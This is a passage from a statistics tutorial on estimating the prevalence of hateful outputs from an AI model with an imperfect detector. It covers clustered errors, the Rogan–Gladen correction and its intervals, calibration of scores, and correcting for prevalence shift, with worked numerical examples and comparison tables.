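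Suppose the 100,000 outputs in the running example are five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Labelling all five answers to 400 random prompts takes 2,000 labels. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is 0.5, the estimated number of hateful outputs has a standard error of about 385, compared with 222 when labelling one answer to each of 2,000 prompts. Spreading the labels over as many prompts as possible is therefore better.

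Clustering matters even more when the aim is to generalise to other prompts of the same kind. If the 100,000 outputs are 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the within-prompt correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. Even perfect labels on all 100,000 outputs would estimate the prevalence for new prompts only as precisely as labels on about 2,000 independent outputs. They would give the exact prevalence in the set itself, but a more precise estimate for other prompts would require more prompts.

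When the clusters differ in size, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. The calculation adds a term for every pair of answers to the same prompt, which is positive when both answers score above the average or both score below it. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that confidence intervals based on these errors also fail when there are few data points. If all 20 hateful outputs in a sample come from four prompts, they give little more information about how often other prompts lead to hate than four hateful outputs would.

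## Correcting the count with the detector's error rates

The detector in the running example flags 60% of hateful outputs and 0.2% of harmless ones. If all 100,000 outputs were harmless, it would flag about 200, but it flags 798. Replacing a harmless output with a hateful one adds 0.6 − 0.002 = 0.598 flags on average, so the 598 extra flags correspond to 598 ÷ 0.598 = 1,000 hateful outputs, which is the true number.

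### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The same calculation in shares comes from solving the flagged-share equation for prevalence:

estimated prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the running detector, that is (0.00798 − 0.002) ÷ (0.60 − 0.002) = 0.01, or 1%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Machine-learning researchers often call it the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses it to correct an automatic judge's labels. The divisor is Youden's J. If J is zero, the detector flags hateful and harmless outputs at the same rate, so the flagged share doesn't depend on the prevalence and can't be used to recover it.

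The estimator assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in the validation sample and in the outputs being measured, but prevalence can differ. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates and a test set in which half the answers were correct, then varied the share of correct answers in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed right on average, while three other methods that use human labels, including prediction-powered inference, became biased. A validation sample can therefore contain much more hate than the outputs being measured, which reduces the number of labels needed to estimate recall.

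Constant error rates are still a strong assumption. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors of machine-written text, with thresholds that gave 1% false positives on human-written benchmark texts. On web pages old enough that language models had written almost none of them, one detector's false positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. If the false positive rate of the detector in the running example were also 4.5 times its validation value, it would be 0.9% instead of 0.2%. The detector would then flag 1.49% of the outputs, and the correction would give an estimate of 2.16%, which is further from the true 1% than the uncorrected figure.

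The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automatic judges that check AI agents' conversations, estimates that the true failure rate is three to six times the flagged rate. It treats this only as an order of magnitude, because the judge's recall of about 0.2 was measured per failure pattern, while the flags were counted per conversation turn. Similarly, recall measured on whole conversations can't correct the share of single responses flagged as hateful.

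### The variance, term by term

The estimate has three sources of random error, and the variance formula has a term for each:

variance = (A + B + C) ÷ J²

- A = flagged share × (1 − flagged share) ÷ number of outputs scored
- B = (1 − prevalence)² × false positive rate × (1 − false positive rate) ÷ number of harmless validation cases
- C = prevalence² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of hateful validation cases

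A is the sampling error in the flagged share, and scoring more outputs can make it as small as needed. B and C come from uncertainty in the false positive rate and recall, and only more human labels reduce them. When hate is rare, the formula multiplies the uncertainty in recall by prevalence squared, which is tiny, but leaves the uncertainty in the false positive rate almost unchanged.

Suppose the validation sample has 5,000 harmless and 200 hateful cases. The corrected estimate for the detector in the running example then has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.75% to 1.25%. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for 66% of the variance, uncertainty in recall for 20%, and uncertainty in the flagged share for 13%.

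Leaving out B and C would shrink the interval to 0.91%–1.09%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the Rogan–Gladen estimator for treating error rates as known. This is a fair criticism of how people often use the estimator, but Rogan and Gladen's own paper included both terms, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

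The formula breaks down when the validation sample happens to contain no false alarms. The estimated false positive rate is then zero, B is zero too, and the formula treats the rate as known exactly. Lee and colleagues use an interval by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel that avoids this by adding a few imaginary cases:

1. Add about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the outputs scored (1.92 of each, for a 95% interval).
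2. Add one correct and one wrong decision to the harmless validation cases, and the same to the hateful ones.
3. Recalculate the estimate and its standard error from the new totals.
4. Shift the centre slightly, to allow for the estimate's dependence on the estimated error rates.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

With 10 false alarms in 5,000 harmless cases and 120 hits in 200 hateful ones, the Lang–Reiczigel interval is 0.72% to 1.24%, close to the simple one. But with no false alarms in 500 harmless cases, the simple interval is 1.15% to 1.51%, which doesn't include the true 1%, and the Lang–Reiczigel interval is 0.35% to 1.68%.

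Another common method is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. *AuAu* resamples the test results and the validation data together, so its intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. But if the validation data contains 500 harmless cases and no false alarms, every resample will also have no false alarms, so the bootstrap, like the simple formula, misses the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate.

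In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. On real comparisons between chatbots, it did so 95% to 99% of the time, with average widths of 18 to 27 percentage points. Those tests provide little evidence about how the interval performs when hate is rare, because the simulated judges had false positive rates of 10% or 30% and the lowest true share tested, apart from zero, was 5%.

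### Why the false positive rate matters most

Finding no false alarms in 500 harmless cases only rules out false positive rates above about 0.6% (three divided by 500), just as a sample with no hate in it only puts an upper limit on prevalence. The detector in the running example has a true false positive rate of 0.2%, and it would raise no false alarms in 37% of samples of 500 harmless cases.

With a flagged share of 0.798% and a recall of 0.60, the corrected prevalence is 0.798 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33% if the false positive rate is zero and 0.198 ÷ 0.594 = 0.33% if it is 0.6%. The estimate can vary by a factor of four even though the detector flagged none of 500 harmless outputs.

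The corrected estimate is just as fragile in a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the validation study had produced no false positives, and −1.0% if it had produced two.

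With too few harmless cases, correcting can do more harm than good. The running detector's uncorrected count is 0.20 percentage points too low. If the validation sample has 500 harmless and 200 hateful cases, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.34 points, so it will usually be further off. It takes about 1,500 harmless cases before the typical errors are equal. (The uncorrected count is close only because prevalence happens to be near break-even, which nobody would know in advance.)

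One way around the problem is to correct the count only within a subset where the thing being counted is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when about one report in a thousand is a true case, a specificity even slightly below perfect makes the corrected count meaningless. It therefore corrects only within a preselected set of reports in which apparent cases are about a thousand times as common. This correction can't recover cases outside the subset. The paper also gives the specificity within the subset as 1.000, with an interval of 1.000 to 1.000, based on 174 reports. Even if all 174 had been true negatives, a false positive rate as high as 1.7% would be consistent with finding no errors. An error rate that size matters much less in a subset where most reports are true cases.

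For hate, it is usually better to have people label flagged outputs. If they label 400 of the 798 flagged outputs, they can estimate the number of hits as 600, give or take about 17. Dividing by a recall of 0.60 gives 1,000 hateful outputs. This calculation doesn't use the false positive rate, and the error from estimating the hits is about 0.03 percentage points. Uncertainty in the false positive rate would contribute 0.10 points, even after people had labelled 5,000 harmless validation cases. Labelling also measures false alarms on the outputs in question, so only recall has to carry over from another set.

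### How to divide the labels

If the validation cases come from a separate collection, it may be possible to choose how many are hateful. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels so that the interval is as short as possible:

harmless cases ÷ hateful cases ≈ (1 ÷ flagged share − 1) × √(false positive rate ÷ miss rate)

For the running detector, this gives 124.3 × √0.005, or about nine harmless cases for each hateful one. With 5,200 labels, the standard error is 0.12 points under this rule and 0.15 points with equal numbers of harmless and hateful cases. The rule assumes that recall is close to 1, but the exact optimum is almost the same at a recall of 0.60.

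The rule requires the error rates as inputs, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot sample with, for instance, ten cases of each kind. That is too small for a hate detector, because ten harmless cases would almost certainly contain no false alarms. After the method adds its two imaginary cases, the estimated false positive rate would be 1 in 12, or 8%. The rule would allot only about 90 of the 5,200 labels to hateful cases, instead of about 530.

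It also assumes that hateful and harmless cases take equal effort to collect. Harmless cases are easy to find in a random sample of outputs, but finding 530 hateful ones at a prevalence of 1% would take about 53,000 labels. Collecting hateful cases from red-team tests takes much less labeling, but the detector's recall on them may differ from its recall on those in a random sample.

If people can label a random sample of the outputs being measured, it may be better not to use the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the rarer class makes up 2% of the population. The classifier detects 94% of that class and wrongly assigns 3% of everything else to it. The uncorrected estimate of the class's share is off by 2.8 percentage points. Correcting it with 1,000 randomly sampled, labelled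 items reduces the typical error to 0.60 points, but using the share of the rare class among those 1,000 items as the estimate gives a typical error of 0.44 points.

For the running detector, too, the corrected count is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. With 2,000 random labels, the standard error is 0.25 points with the correction and 0.22 with only the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on comparisons between chatbots, and none was accurate enough for its corrected judgments to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Methods that combine human labels with the detector's judgments can do better still. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with labels from the same outputs, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance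 than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is more useful when one validation sample has to be reused for many sets of outputs, such as a new set each month, or when the sample's hateful cases come from a collection deliberately enriched with hate speech.

### Choosing a threshold for the correction

When hate is rare, the threshold with the largest J isn't always the best one for the correction. The table compares three possible settings of a detector when 1% of outputs are hateful, using 100,000 scored outputs, 5,000 harmless validation cases and 200 hateful ones. The last four columns are standard errors in percentage points:

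| Recall | False positive rate | J | From the flagged share | From the false positive rate | From recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The detector with a recall of 0.80 finds twice as many hateful outputs as the one with a recall of 0.40, and its J is almost twice as large, but its corrected estimate is only half as precise. Its false positive rate is 40 times higher, which makes the uncertainty in that rate about six times larger. Dividing by the larger J offsets only part of that increase.

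The high threshold loses its advantage when the validation set has fewer hateful cases. With 20 instead of 200, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points at a recall of 0.40 and 0.28 at a recall of 0.80. If prevalence is 0.1%, none of the three settings is precise enough even with 200 hateful cases, because the standard errors are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.26 percentage points.

The figure for the strictest setting is also a little optimistic. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the detector raises an average of 2.5 false alarms in a sample of 5,000 harmless cases, and it raises none in 8% of such samples.

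A corrected estimate can be biased if it uses the false positive rate that the threshold was meant to achieve, because the actual rate may differ. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* simulated tests with a target rate of 0.5% and a true prevalence of 5%. With only 50 known negatives for setting the threshold, the simplest method gave corrected estimates that were about two percentage points too high on average, because 50 cases are too few to locate a score that only one negative in 200 exceeds. With 200 negatives, the average error fell to one point or less.

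### Estimates below zero

If the flagged share is lower than the estimated false positive rate, the corrected prevalence is negative. *Estimate true prevalence and the expected number of false positives*, a manual page for the epidemiology package epiR, gives an example from Australia. Six of 151 young children (4.0%) tested positive for a stomach bacterium, but the test's false positive rate was assumed to be 7.3%, so the corrected prevalence was −4%.

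A negative estimate can come from chance or from a wrong error rate. If the detector in the running example was validated on 5,000 harmless and 200 hateful cases and prevalence is 0.1%, chance alone makes the estimate negative nearly one time in five. An estimate many standard errors below zero is unlikely to be due to chance, and the false positive rate from validation probably doesn't apply to these outputs. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which counts papers that use large AI models, the expected number of false positives sometimes exceeded the whole count for groups of papers with very low rates of use.

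The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, or "clip" them, as Lee and colleagues' code does. This is reasonable for a single published figure, since prevalence can't be negative, but it biases averages upward. Suppose a model produces no hate, and researchers repeatedly estimate its prevalence with this detector and a fresh validation sample of this size. The estimates average about zero before clipping but 0.04% afterward, because only the positive errors remain. Averages and comparisons should therefore use the unclipped figures. Reports should also give the upper end of the interval beside a clipped zero, so that readers don't take it as proof that the model never produces hate.

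For such cases, epiR recommends a Bayesian approach. It starts with a prior for prevalence and one for each error rate. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The data then make some combinations of prevalence and error rates more probable and others less. Because the prior for prevalence gives no probability to negative values, the result can't be negative.

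In the example with no false alarms in 500 harmless cases, we can treat the recall of 0.60 and the flagged share of 0.798% as known. Flat priors, which treat all values of prevalence and the false positive rate as equally plausible, then give a 95% interval for prevalence of 0.28% to 1.32%, with a median of 1.11%. The data are weak enough that the prior matters, and replacing the flat prior on the false positive rate with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be uninformative, moves the median to 1.26%. A Bayesian estimate should therefore be reported with its prior and with the result under a different one.

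### Borrowing error rates from another model

To compare two models, one could label a validation sample from each. It is cheaper to measure the detector's error rates on one model and use them for both. The false positive rate then cancels when one corrected estimate is subtracted from the other:

estimated difference = difference in flagged share ÷ J

Using shared error rates for both models makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose 0.1% of model A's outputs and 0.2% of model B's are hateful, and the detector from the running example scores 100,000 outputs from each. With separate validation samples of 5,000 harmless and 200 hateful cases, the difference of 0.10 percentage points has a standard error of 0.16 points, which is too large to detect it. With shared error rates, the standard error is 0.04 points.

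That precision is real only if the detector does make errors at the same rates on both models. Fiedler derives the bias when it doesn't. In terms of hate, if model B's estimate uses rates measured on model A, it is too high by

[prevalence in B × (recall on B − recall on A) + (1 − prevalence in B) × (false positive rate on B − false positive rate on A)] ÷ J on A

At a prevalence of 1%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate shifts the running detector's estimate by a third of a percentage point, as much as a gap of 20 points in recall does.

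In the earlier example, the cleaner model, which swears a lot, has a prevalence of 0.2%, a false positive rate of 1% and a flagged share of 1.12%. Correcting its flagged share with the other model's false positive rate of 0.2% gives an estimate of 1.54%, compared with 1.00% for the other model. The cleaner model already looked more hateful by 0.32 percentage points before the correction, which widens the gap to 0.54 points.

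Fiedler found the same effect in simulations of two models whose true accuracies differed by five percentage points. The judge's J was fixed at 0.3 for the first model and varied for the second. When J reached 0.6 for the second model, the comparison using shared error rates was more biased than the one using raw judgments, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

Borrowed rates did more damage in Fiedler's case study of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models whose ranking in biology the raw judgments had reversed. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures:

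| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judgments | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with each model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
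| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the correction with borrowed error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that firmly excluded the true difference. Using each model's own error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, so the correction multiplied every small error by about eleven.

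Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. In biology, J was about 0.3 higher on Qwen's answers than on Gemma's, which was a clear warning. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, yet correcting with borrowed rates still put Qwen confidently ahead when the models were practically tied. Passing this check is therefore not enough, as Fiedler acknowledges.

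The check is even weaker when hate is rare. J is almost equal to recall when the false positive rate is tiny, so it barely changes with the false positive rate, which matters most here. In the swearing example, J is 0.598 on one model and 0.590 on the other. No realistic validation sample would be large enough to detect this difference, and it would seem negligible even if detected. Yet borrowing the error rates makes the less hateful model look more hateful. The check therefore has to compare the false positive rates directly.

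Estimating separate error rates for each model doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, using 10% of the human votes to estimate a judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw judgments reproduced the human ranking in none of 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected ones did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw judgments reproduced it in 86 splits and the corrected ones in 46, because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. When 40% of the votes were used to estimate error rates, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, increasing the number of splits with the right ranking from 61 to 75.

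When hate is rare, labelling every flagged output from both models often takes the least work. In the example with prevalences of 0.1% and 0.2%, the detector flags about 260 outputs from model A and 320 from model B, so people would label 580 in total. They would find about 60 hateful outputs from model A and 120 from model B, a difference too large to be chance. Labelling removes the false alarms, so they no longer affect the comparison, even if one model swears more than the other. The detector's recall could still differ between the models, but it would have to be twice as high on model B's outputs to explain the whole gap.

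## Turning hate scores into probabilities and averaging them

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses a count of flagged outputs, which requires a score threshold. An alternative is to convert each score into the probability that the output is hateful, then average these probabilities over all outputs. The average estimates prevalence directly, without classifying individual outputs.

### Why an average needs no threshold

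Scores are calibrated when they behave as probabilities, so that about a fifth of the outputs with a score of 0.2 are hateful. Raw scores often don't behave this way, even when they run from 0 to 1. The table below splits the running example's 100,000 outputs into four score bands, using the bell curves from earlier. Each band's contribution is its number of outputs times the probability that one of them is hateful:

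| Score, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | Outputs | Probability of hate | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.88 | 798 | 75% | 600 |
| 2.00 to 2.88 | 2,325 | 11.7% | 271 |
| 1.57 to 2.00 | 3,633 | 1.9% | 70 |
| Below 1.57 | 93,244 | 0.063% | 59 |
| All | 100,000 | 1% on average | 1,000 |

Only the top band has a probability above 0.5. Flagging bands at that threshold would flag all 798 outputs in the top band, including 198 false alarms, and miss 400 hateful outputs in the three lower bands. This low recall doesn't harm the average, which counts the lower bands as 271, 70 and 59 hateful outputs. The average also corrects for the false alarms by counting the top band as 600.

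Sometimes no calibrated score reaches 0.5. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, calibrated a language model's scores on 588 questions, of which 5.95% belonged to the class of interest. The raw scores averaged 0.217. After calibration, the highest score was 0.375 in one version of the test and 0.450 in another. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged no questions, but calibrated scores like these can still average to the right rate.

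Good calibration doesn't show that a detector can tell hateful outputs from harmless ones. *Knowing the Store* notes that a program giving every question a score of 5.95% would have had no calibration error. It would be useless on a new set because it would report 5.95% whatever the true share.

### Fitting a calibration curve

A calibration curve maps each score to the share of outputs with that score that are hateful. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) defines it the same way for content that breaks a platform's rules. To fit a curve, people label a sample of outputs and compare the labels with the scores. The simplest method is to divide the scores into bands and use the share of labeled outputs in each band that are hateful, as in the table.

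Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The constant a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it rises. A logistic regression of the human labels on the scores estimates both. For the bell-curve detector at a prevalence of 1%, the true curve has exactly this shape, with a = 3.13 and b = −9.49. It gives a probability of 4% at a score of 2.00, 38% at 2.88 and 81% at 3.50. Outputs scoring above 2.88 have an average probability of 75% because many score well above that value. Estimating two constants takes relatively few labels, but if the true curve has a different shape, more labels won't fix the resulting error.

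Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm is called pool-adjacent-violators, which *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026), a paper on forensic evidence, traces to 1955. It sorts the labelled outputs by score, writes 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and merges neighbours wherever the values fall. Take the earlier list of ten outputs, in which the hateful ones ranked first, third and sixth. From the lowest score to the highest, the labels are

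0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1

The fifth label is higher than the sixth and seventh, so the algorithm pools these three and gives each a probability of 1/3. It also pools the eighth and ninth and gives each 1/2. The four lowest-scoring outputs get 0 and the highest-scoring output gets 1. The probabilities add up to three, the number of hateful outputs.

The curve gives a probability of zero to every output that scores below the lowest-scoring hateful one in the sample, which is a problem when hate is rare. If the sample contained no hate from the lowest band, the estimate would omit that band's 59 hateful outputs, as it would with stratified sampling. Overestimating the band's probability can cause a larger error. If the curve gave the band a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.063%, the band would contribute 186 hateful outputs instead of 59, and the estimated prevalence would rise to 1.13%.

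The labelled sample can contain more high-scoring outputs than a random sample would, because this doesn't change the hateful share at any given score. Wu and Resnick (2024) tested this in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* with simulated data, labelling up to 200 items from each of ten score bands. In a dataset that was 20.0% positive, the raw scores averaged 39.7% and the calibrated scores averaged 20.4%.

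Sampling by score doesn't bias the curve that converts scores to probabilities, but adding hateful examples from a red-team collection raises the hateful share at every score and so raises the whole curve. Extra hateful examples of the same kind don't bias estimates of recall or the false positive rate, though unweighted sampling by score does.

Wu and Resnick point out that for a single set of outputs, a detector is useful mainly for choosing what to label. A random labelled sample already gives an unbiased estimate. Calibration becomes more useful when the same calibration curve is applied to many later sets, but the curve must then be accurate for those sets too.

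### What balanced training data does to scores

Developers often train hate detectors on data with a much higher share of hate than occurs in actual use. They may collect equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples, or repeat the hateful ones (oversampling). They may also use class weights, which count errors on hateful examples more heavily during training. These methods can help the detector learn what hate looks like, because a few hateful examples among thousands of harmless ones would otherwise have little influence.

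A detector's scores tend to be too high when hateful text is more common in its training data than in the outputs being measured. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* explains that a classifier's scores depend on the prevalence in its training data, especially for items that are hard to classify. If a text gives no information about its class, its score is the training prevalence. A detector trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples would give such a text 0.5, even in a set where only 1% of outputs are hateful.

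Suppose the bell-curve detector's scores are perfectly calibrated for a set that is half hateful. Harmless outputs then score 0.087 on average and hateful ones 0.913. In the running example, where 1% of outputs are hateful, the average score is

0.99 × 0.087 + 0.01 × 0.913 = 0.095

Averaging the scores overstates hate nearly tenfold, although each score would be a correct probability in the balanced set.

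Class weights have the same effect. A weight of 19 on the hateful examples multiplies the predicted odds of hate by about 19, so training with this weight on data that is 5% hateful is like training on balanced data. Balancing the classes therefore changes the prevalence built into the scores, usually to one much further from the truth.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, there is a simple way to correct the scores. The odds of hate are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

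odds of hate at a given score = (how common the score is among hateful outputs ÷ how common it is among harmless ones) × prevalence odds

Under prevalence shift, hateful and harmless texts each score as before, so the ratio in brackets stays the same and only the prevalence odds change:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Take a score of 0.9 that is calibrated for a set that is half hateful. In a set that is 1% hateful, the prevalence odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The new odds are 9 ÷ 99, or 0.091, which is a probability of about 8%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

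| Score calibrated at 50% hate | Probability at 1% hate | Probability at 0.1% hate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

When hate is rare, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to very different probabilities that a text is hateful. If a service rounds scores to two decimals, 0.996 and 1 both become 1.00, so the correction becomes unreliable for the highest scores, where most of the detectable hate is.

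The correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The constant is 4.6 when prevalence changes from 50% to 1%. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that the required constant differs between groups if prevalence changes more in one group than in another. If a new model produces less hate about Muslims but as much as before about women, no single constant is right for both.

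The constant can also come from human labels. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a medical study, sets the constant so that the corrected scores of a labelled pilot sample average to the share of positive cases in that sample. This improves the individual probabilities but adds nothing to the prevalence estimate for the pilot, because the average is set to equal the share that people found.

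### The Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker procedure

The odds correction requires the new prevalence, which is the unknown. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed estimating it by iteration, using only the scores of the new outputs and the prevalence for which those scores are calibrated:

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every original score from the old prevalence to the current estimate.
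3. Average the corrected scores, and make this average the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the bell-curve detector with scores calibrated at 50% hate, the successive estimates on the running example are 50%, 9.5%, 3.2%, 1.8%, 1.3% and 1.1%, before settling at 1%. The procedure is an instance of expectation–maximization, a general method for fitting statistical models when some information is missing, in this case the labels. It searches for the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. If the detector gives only two scores, one for flagged outputs and one for the rest, the procedure ends at the Rogan–Gladen estimate, or at zero if that estimate is negative.

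The answer can be badly wrong if the scores are slightly miscalibrated. Suppose the running detector gives only two scores. If these are correct for a half-hateful set, flagged outputs score about 0.997 and the others 0.286. Now change only the score of the flagged outputs:

| Score of flagged outputs | False positive rate that the scores imply | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 (correct) | 0.2% | 1.0% |
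| 0.990 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.980 | 1.2% | 0% |

A score of 0.980 implies a false positive rate of 1.2%, but the detector flags only 0.8% of the outputs. The procedure therefore counts every flag as a false alarm and estimates that none of the outputs are hateful. This result comes from an error of less than two points in the score, which few people would notice on a balanced test set.

*SignalCount* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that estimates how many database records match a description. Averaging calibrated probabilities gave an overall total 1.15 times the true count. The standard correction for prevalence shift brought this to 0.96 times, but it more than doubled the median error of individual counts, from 28.7% to 66.7%. For the rarest group of descriptions, the estimated total fell from 1.09 times the true count to 0.05 times. The overall total did not reveal this undercount,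 and the developers left the correction out.

In October 2026, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested the procedure in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They used HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, and four datasets on other subjects. They resampled the test posts to change how common each class was. One of the systems was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user defines.

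Jev hadn't been trained on HateXplain, so it had no training prevalence from which to start the correction. Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on a separate set of posts instead, which requires no labels. They measured calibration error by grouping the predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Treatment of Jev's scores on HateXplain | Average calibration error after prevalence shift |
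|---|---|
| None | 0.271 |
| Iterative procedure, no labels | 0.254 |
| Calibration on labelled posts, then the iterative procedure | 0.071 |

The iterative procedure alone removed little of the error, because most of it was there before the prevalence changed. Jev's confidence was at least 90% on 45.5% of the unshifted test posts, but only 67.4% of those predictions were right. The three models of this type that Iqbal and colleagues tested also gave hate speech an average probability between 44% and 58%, although it made up only 30.9% of the posts. For every model that hadn't been trained on the dataset, starting the procedure from the true class shares instead of the model's average prediction made calibration worse than no correction, because the procedure treated the model's bias as a change in prevalence.

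On HateXplain, Jev gave the correct label a probability of zero for about 7% of the posts. Multiplying the odds could not fix these mistakes, because zero times any number is still zero.

These results support calibrating with human labels before using the procedure, but they provide little evidence of how well it measures rare hate. They measure calibration error rather than error in prevalence, and hate was common in the original data. The test also favoured the procedure because resampling left the texts within each class unchanged. A new model version or a change in what users ask could change both those texts and the prevalence of hate.

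### Two assumptions about what stays the same

To measure a new set without new labels, we have to assume that some property of the old set still holds. Wu and Resnick distinguish two properties that might stay the same, and each permits different estimators.

If the calibration curve is stable, a score of 0.3 means the same probability of hate in the old and new sets, so one can pass the new scores through the old curve and average the results. If the score distributions within each class are stable, hateful and harmless outputs each score as they did before, but their proportions may change. This is called prevalence shift, and under it one can use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, Forman's mixture model and median sweep, and the iterative procedure. If prevalence changes, the calibration curve and the score distributions within each class can't both be stable unless the detector separates the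 classes perfectly.

In the running example, a curve with just two values is enough to show how much the choice matters. In the labelled set, 75% of flagged outputs and 0.40% of unflagged ones were hateful. Someone then runs the detector on a new set:

| Flagged share in the new set | Prevalence if the calibration curve is stable | Prevalence if the class distributions are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
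| 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The old curve understates changes in the amount of hate, while the other assumption overstates them. If hate falls to 0.2% of outputs and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, the detector flags 0.32% of outputs and the old curve gives an estimate of 0.64%. That is twice the flagged share and more than three times the true rate. For a model that produced no hate, the estimate would be 0.55%. *SignalCount* found the same kind of error in its averaged probabilities. Where matches were rarer than in the data used to fit the calibration, its totals were 1.38 times too high.

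Wu and Resnick simulated both situations, each with a strong and a weak classifier. They fitted everything on a base set and then estimated the share of positive items in a new one:

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share, base set | True share, new set | Mixture model | Average with the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
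| Class distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave nearly correct estimates when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 percentage points and the weak one by 36 to 65. A better detector is therefore useful even if one plans to correct its count, because the choice of assumption matters less.

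### Judging which assumption holds

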